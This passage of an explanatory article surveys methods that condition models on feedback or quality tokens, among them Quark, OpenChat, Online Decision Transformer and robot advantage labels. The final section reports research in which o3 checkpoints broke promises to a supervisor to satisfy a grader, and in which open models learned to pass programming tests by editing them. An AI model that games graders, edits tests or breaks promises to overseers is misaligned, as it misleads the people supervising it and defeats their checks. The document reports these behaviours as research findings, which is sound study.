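The marker added 21.3 points without the weights and 16.8 points with them. The weights added 7.8 points without the marker but only 3.3 with it.

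The theory explains why the weights add so little once the marker is present. Every conversation from a given source has the same weight, so the weights act like a change in how often each marker occurs, which doesn't affect the ideal policy under either marker. The extra 3.3 points could come from the network's shared parameters, which the GPT-3.5 conversations affect less when their weight is lower. Chance may also have contributed, since one of the three benchmarks has only 80 questions.

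Without a marker, the weights do change the ideal policy. GPT-4 supplied about 9% of the conversations. Giving each GPT-3.5 conversation a weight of 0.1 raises GPT-4's share to about 48%, so the two sources are roughly balanced even though each GPT-4 conversation counts ten times as much.

Training on the GPT-4 conversations alone gave a win rate of 64.5%, lower than either version with markers. Training on the GPT-3.5 conversations alone gave 42.8%, yet they evidently taught the model something it could use when given the GPT-4 marker. Models trained on labelled failures benefited similarly.

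Wang and colleagues also replaced the GPT-4 marker with the GPT-3.5 marker at test time. Performance fell substantially, so the marker was selecting between behaviours the model had learned. An ideally conditioned model would score about 42.8% under the GPT-3.5 marker, and a higher score would suggest that skills from the GPT-4 conversations had carried over.

The swap changes more than quality because the marker identifies a source, and GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 also differ in style. GPT-4 as a judge may also favour text that resembles its own. Such a preference can't fully explain the model's success, since the model also beat other open models of its size when GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 judged one of the benchmarks.

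Placing the marker only at the start of a conversation worked much worse than placing it at every turn, perhaps because its effect weakens over a long text. Swapping the marker can therefore have little effect simply because it is too far from the output.

### Quark's loop

In OpenChat the data stay fixed. In Quark, which Lu and colleagues tested on toxic text among other problems, the model produces new data as it learns. The procedure begins with GPT-2 writing a continuation for each of 85,000 prompts and a commercial classifier scoring the results. It then repeats three steps:

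1. Sort all the continuations collected so far by score, divide them into five equal groups and give each group its own token.
2. Train the model on all five groups, with each token in front of its continuations and a KL penalty for moving away from the original GPT-2.
3. Ask the model for new continuations with the best token, score them and add them to the collection.

Lu and colleagues had each model write 25 continuations for each prompt and recorded the toxicity of the worst one. The average across prompts was 0.527 for GPT-2, 0.218 for PPO and 0.196 for Quark. The chance that at least one of the 25 was toxic fell from 52% with GPT-2 to 4.4% with PPO and 3.5% with Quark.

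They also tracked toxicity under all five tokens during training. It fell steadily under every token, including the worst. At each point, the worst token gave the most toxic text and the best token the least, with the others in order between them. Training therefore produced both conditioning, seen in the order of the tokens, and a shift, seen in the fall under each fixed token.

The meaning of a given token in Quark changes during training, because the groups are relative to everything collected so far and that collection improves. Suppose that toxicity scores start out spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that the model reproduces each group perfectly. The best token then covers scores from 0 to 0.2, and the worst covers 0.8 to 1. One round of sampling with the best token doubles the collection and puts 60% of it between 0 and 0.2. The best fifth now ends at about 0.07, and the worst fifth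 begins at 0.6. Average toxicity under the worst token falls from 0.9 to 0.8, although the model still reproduces that token's group perfectly. A continuation that scores 0.15 moves from the best group to the middle one.

Part of the improvement under the worst token therefore comes from relabeling. One way to measure the rest would be to keep the original cut-off scores throughout training. If toxicity under the worst token still fell, the model would have become less able, or at least less likely, to produce the kind of text the token originally stood for. The KL penalty slightly complicates the comparison because it pulls the policies under all five tokens towards the same original model, which narrows the gap between them.

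Quark also combines well with unlikelihood training, a loss that acts on the weights directly. In experiments to stop GPT-2 from repeating itself, human raters gave average overall scores of 2.77 to Quark, 3.00 to unlikelihood training, and 3.87 to the two combined.

### Which token collects the new data

The training step in Quark draws equally from all five token groups and has no term that favors the best one. The preference for the best group comes from the token the program chooses when it collects new data.

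The table shows how this choice affects accuracy in the three-answer example. The first-round model generates new data under different labels, these data replace the old, and the table gives the accuracy after a second round of training on them.

| Label used to collect the new data | Accuracy under "good" | Accuracy under "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| "Good" | 98% | 67% |
| Both labels, in their original proportions | 88% | 24% |
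| "Bad" | 67% | 11% |

If the program uses both labels in their original proportions, the new data have the same distribution as the old, and nothing improves. If it uses "bad", the same loop makes the model worse under both labels. The 67% appears twice because each of those policies results from one "good" verdict and one "bad" verdict, and their order doesn't matter.

Lu and colleagues ran several of these variants on GPT-2. Higher perplexity, measured with a larger language model, indicates less natural text.

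| Source of new data | Groups used in training | Average worst toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current model, best token | All | 0.194 | 12.72 |
| Current model, random token | All | 0.286 | 12.40 |
| Original GPT-2 | All | 0.291 | 12.53 |
| Current model, best token | Best only | 0.115 | 21.92 |
| Current model, no token | Best only | 0.263 | 14.19 |

Sampling with random tokens worked about as well as collecting more text from the original GPT-2, as the theory predicts. The five groups are equal in size, so a model that follows a randomly chosen token reproduces the existing collection.

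The model in the third row learned only from the original GPT-2's text, so its low toxicity comes from conditioning on the best token. This conditioning accounts for around 70% of the total reduction from GPT-2's toxicity of about 0.53, and sampling with the best token accounts for the rest. These shares are approximate because the figure for GPT-2 comes from a different set of prompts.

In the last row, the evaluation acts almost purely as a learning signal, because the model receives no evaluative token and trains only on the best fifth of the collection. The model reached 0.263, so selection alone and conditioning alone had similar effects in this experiment, and the full loop did clearly better than either.

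The fourth row is harder to explain. A model trained only on the best group always sees the same token, so the token carries no information about the text. In theory the result should match the last row, but toxicity was less than half as high. The new token may give the network an easy place to store what it learns, or it may weaken the original model's influence. Lu and colleagues suspect that the model overfitted to the best group, and its text was indeed much less natural and varied.

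### Asking for positive critiques

The feedback-conditional policy of Luo and colleagues has a similar second stage. After training on a fixed set of critiques and answers, the model receives new mathematics problems, each with a positive critique drawn at random from the data. It writes four answers to each problem, and GPT-5-nano writes a new critique of each answer. The model then trains on each answer preceded by its new critique, even if the critique is negative.

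This stage raised average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks from 28.8% to 38.7%. GRPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method that scores each answer relative to others for the same problem, brought the base model to 38.4%. The comparison depends on the settings, since the feedback-conditional policy reached only 35.3% with one weight update per round of sampling instead of four. On general reasoning, the policy improved from 43.5% to 47.8%, compared with 47.5% for the best version with GRPO.

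GPT-5-nano gave the GRPO model's answers higher scores, although they were no more accurate. The higher scores are unsurprising, because GRPO trained directly on GPT-5-nano's scores. Luo and colleagues see the result as a sign that their method is less prone to reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing the task better.

The positive critiques came from the same pool throughout, so the requests stayed roughly constant while the score rose by 9.9 points. That gain is more than twice the 4.7 points that a positive critique had added on MATH500 before this stage. The two gains were measured on different benchmarks, but most of the improvement over the base model seems to have come from the repeated sampling.

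Luo and colleagues appear to have used the model from before the second stage when they swapped positive critiques for negative ones. Accuracy under the positive critique was 68.5%, which fits that model, whereas the later one reached 76.5% on the same benchmark. Repeating the swap on the later model would show whether accuracy under the negative critique rises from 17.1%. A rise would mean that the second stage improved the answers the model has to choose from. If accuracy stayed at 17.1%, the model would have become better only at meeting positive requests.

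The loop amplifies whatever the requested critique contains, including parts that have little to do with correctness. Many positive critiques praised an answer for being concise. When Luo and colleagues used these critiques as requests, answers became steadily shorter and training became unstable. After they removed the requests that mentioned length, answers kept getting longer, as they do under GRPO.

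The ratchet works like the loop in the three-answer example. A request for a concise answer produces short answers, and GPT-5-nano is most likely to label the shortest of these "concise". Training pairs those answers with the word "concise", so the next request produces even shorter ones. This continues as long as the program keeps requesting concise answers, even if no one prefers extreme brevity.

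### When the return token stops mattering

*Online Decision Transformer* (Zheng, Zhang and Grover, 2022) applies a similar loop to agents with return tokens. After training on recorded episodes, the agent plays new ones with a target of twice the expert's return. The program relabels each episode with the return it actually earned, adds it to a memory and drops the oldest episode. The agent then trains on the memory before it plays again.

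With medium data, the loop raised the hopper's score from 67.0 to 97.5, but the half-cheetah's score stayed at about 42. Relabeling was essential to the hopper's improvement, which soon stopped at a lower level in a version that kept the requested returns as labels.

Zheng and colleagues tested a range of targets on the hopper before and after the loop. Before the loop, higher targets led to higher returns up to a target of about 0.85, apparently measured as a fraction of the expert's return. After the loop, the return levelled off at a target of only about 0.1. Nearly every target then produced about the same good performance, so the shift was large and most of the gap had disappeared.

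The likely cause is the data. A change in the token's meaning can't explain this, because a return of 0.3 is the same return before and after training. The memory begins with the highest-return episodes from the original data, and all new episodes are collected using a single high target. As performance improves, fewer examples remain of what to do when the target is low. The agent is then much like one trained on uniform expert play, which gains nothing from using its return token.

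Zheng and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by analyzing the loss. If training converges, every new episode comes from the policy conditioned on the high target, but is labeled with the return it earned. The loss therefore pushes the policy conditioned on each of these returns towards the policy conditioned on the high target.

Quark's tokens stayed in order under a loop that looks very similar. However, Quark keeps its early samples, and its collection always has a worst fifth, so training continues to reinforce the difference between the tokens. Whether a label keeps its effect through repeated training seems to depend partly on which samples are kept and how they are labelled. A developer who wants a model to keep following requests for unfavourable outputs has to keep unfavourable examples in the data.

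### Robots that train on their own attempts

*π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that the robotics company Physical Intelligence used for robots that fold laundry, assemble boxes and make espresso. A large model reads camera images and an instruction, then a written label, either "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative", just before it produces the robot's movements.

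A second network supplies these labels. It estimates how many steps remain until the task succeeds, and each action's advantage is estimated from that. The label is positive if the advantage is above a threshold for the task. When people took control to correct the robot, their corrections always received the positive label. The label is also left out at random during training, so the model learns a default, as it does with a null token.

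After training on demonstrations, the robot attempts the task, and both networks train again on everything collected so far. On the espresso task and on folding varied laundry, this roughly doubled the number of successes per hour and halved the failure rate. On a T-shirt that the robot often folded with its collar facing down, two rounds of 600 attempts each raised the success rate to 97% without human corrections.

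Amin and colleagues also trained policies on the same robot data with PPO and with advantage-weighted regression, which puts the advantage in the loss instead of the input. Both policies folded far fewer T-shirts per hour. The comparison with advantage-weighted regression isn't quite fair, because that policy started from a model trained without advantage labels. Still, the result agrees with the simulated-robot experiments of Frans and colleagues, where giving the model the label also usually worked better than weighting the loss.

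The label's meaning changes here too, because an advantage compares an action with the average behaviour in the data, and that average improves as the robot practises. A slow but successful fold might count as positive in the first round and negative in a later one. The two networks restart from their original pretrained versions in each round, so any improvement carries over between rounds through the data and the labels, not through accumulated changes to the weights.

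The published results come from robots running with the positive label. A run with "Advantage: negative" would help show how much of the improvement depends on the label. If the robot still folded almost as well, most of the improvement would have come from better data, whereas slow, clumsy folding would mean that most of it came from the label. Running the robot without a label would be an even safer test, since the model was also trained without one.

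Later work keeps the basic scheme but changes the policy's input. *GigaBrain-0.5M* (2026) uses a model to predict both future states and value, and gives both predictions to the policy. *ALIGN* (2026) predicts the label directly instead of estimating a score and applying a threshold. It also examines how to feed the label into the part of the network that produces movements.

### Moving the label's effect into the default

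All the methods above still put a label in the input when someone uses the model. Self-distillation from feedback, an approach that emerged in 2026, aims to make the label unnecessary. The same model plays two parts. As the teacher, it reads a question together with feedback $c$. As the student, it reads only the question. Training moves the student's predictions towards the teacher's, for example by minimising

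$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot \mid c, x)\big).$$

The feedback conditions the teacher and serves as a learning signal for the student. In the three-answer example, the student's default accuracy would rise from 50% to 88% if its teacher were conditioned on "good". Removing the token would then not lower the student's accuracy, because the default would already include the token's effect.

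The labels are also no longer symmetric. Conditional training can use "bad" as safely as "good", since the model gives bad answers only when it sees the "bad" label. A student that learned from a teacher conditioned on "bad" would fall to 24% even without a label. The developer therefore has to decide which feedback the student should learn from.

This applies to labels that describe the answer still to come. Feedback can also describe an earlier attempt, and then criticism may be just as useful as praise. If the teacher reads that its previous answer used the wrong formula, it can avoid that formula, and the student can learn from the improved answer. But the teacher has to treat the criticism as information about a mistake, not as a request for another bad answer.

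Distillation can also copy effects unrelated to valence. A student would learn the changes that positive and negative feedback both cause, which *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit* measured. A control with neutral or irrelevant feedback would show how much of the student's change depends on the feedback's assessment of quality.

### When reinforcement learning creates something to condition on

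A capable model can often infer from its situation what a grader would reward, and it can learn to act on that inference. This can happen even in ordinary reinforcement learning, where the model never reads the grader's verdicts and so there are no verdict tokens to swap. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) tested whether this tendency grows during training.

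The researchers used versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in one reinforcement-learning run that included no safety training. They fine-tuned two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task, while company leaders want honesty. In the other copy's documents, these preferences were reversed. The documents described only the preferences and never showed a model acting on them.

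Both copies then faced a programming task in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool. Finishing the task meant breaking that promise. The table shows how often each copy broke it.

| Version of o3 | Documents in which the grader rewards finishing | Documents in which the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

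The gap grew from 16 to 78 points. The odds of a broken promise were about twice as high with the first set of documents as with the second in the early version, and about 68 times as high in the late version. The two columns also moved in opposite directions. In Quark, training reduced toxicity under every token, whereas here it made the model's honesty depend more on what the grader supposedly favored.

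The changes within each column are less certain than the gap. In the early version, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking well below its usual rate, probably because they all discuss honesty at length. Comparing the two copies largely cancels out this shared effect.

Højmark and colleagues reversed the leaders' preference along with the grader's because, in early tests that changed what only one party wanted, the models often inferred that others wanted the same. A model might then follow the grader only because it took the grader's preference as a clue to the user's. Putting the two in conflict removes that explanation, but the test can now show only which party has more influence.

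A late version might also have absorbed the documents better than an early one. To check for this, the researchers set four parties (the grader, users, company leaders and an invented European law) against each other in pairs over harmless matters of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 sets of tasks, the grader's influence grew relative to the other three. The gaps among those three changed comparatively little, so better absorption of documents in general is an unlikely explanation.

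Unlike a token swap, this method puts the information about the grader in the weights, so the two copies are different models. The researchers kept it out of the prompt because a capable model may recognise such a prompt as a test and behave accordingly. However, fine-tuning could have changed other things too. The evidence on growth during training also comes from a single run and mostly from short programming tasks.

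The result was similar in two open models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained with reinforcement learning until they learned to pass programming tests by editing the tests. On one point of coding style, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5. Redwood had already noticed that gpt-oss-120b learned to seek reward faster than Kimi K2.5 and reasoned about it more openly.
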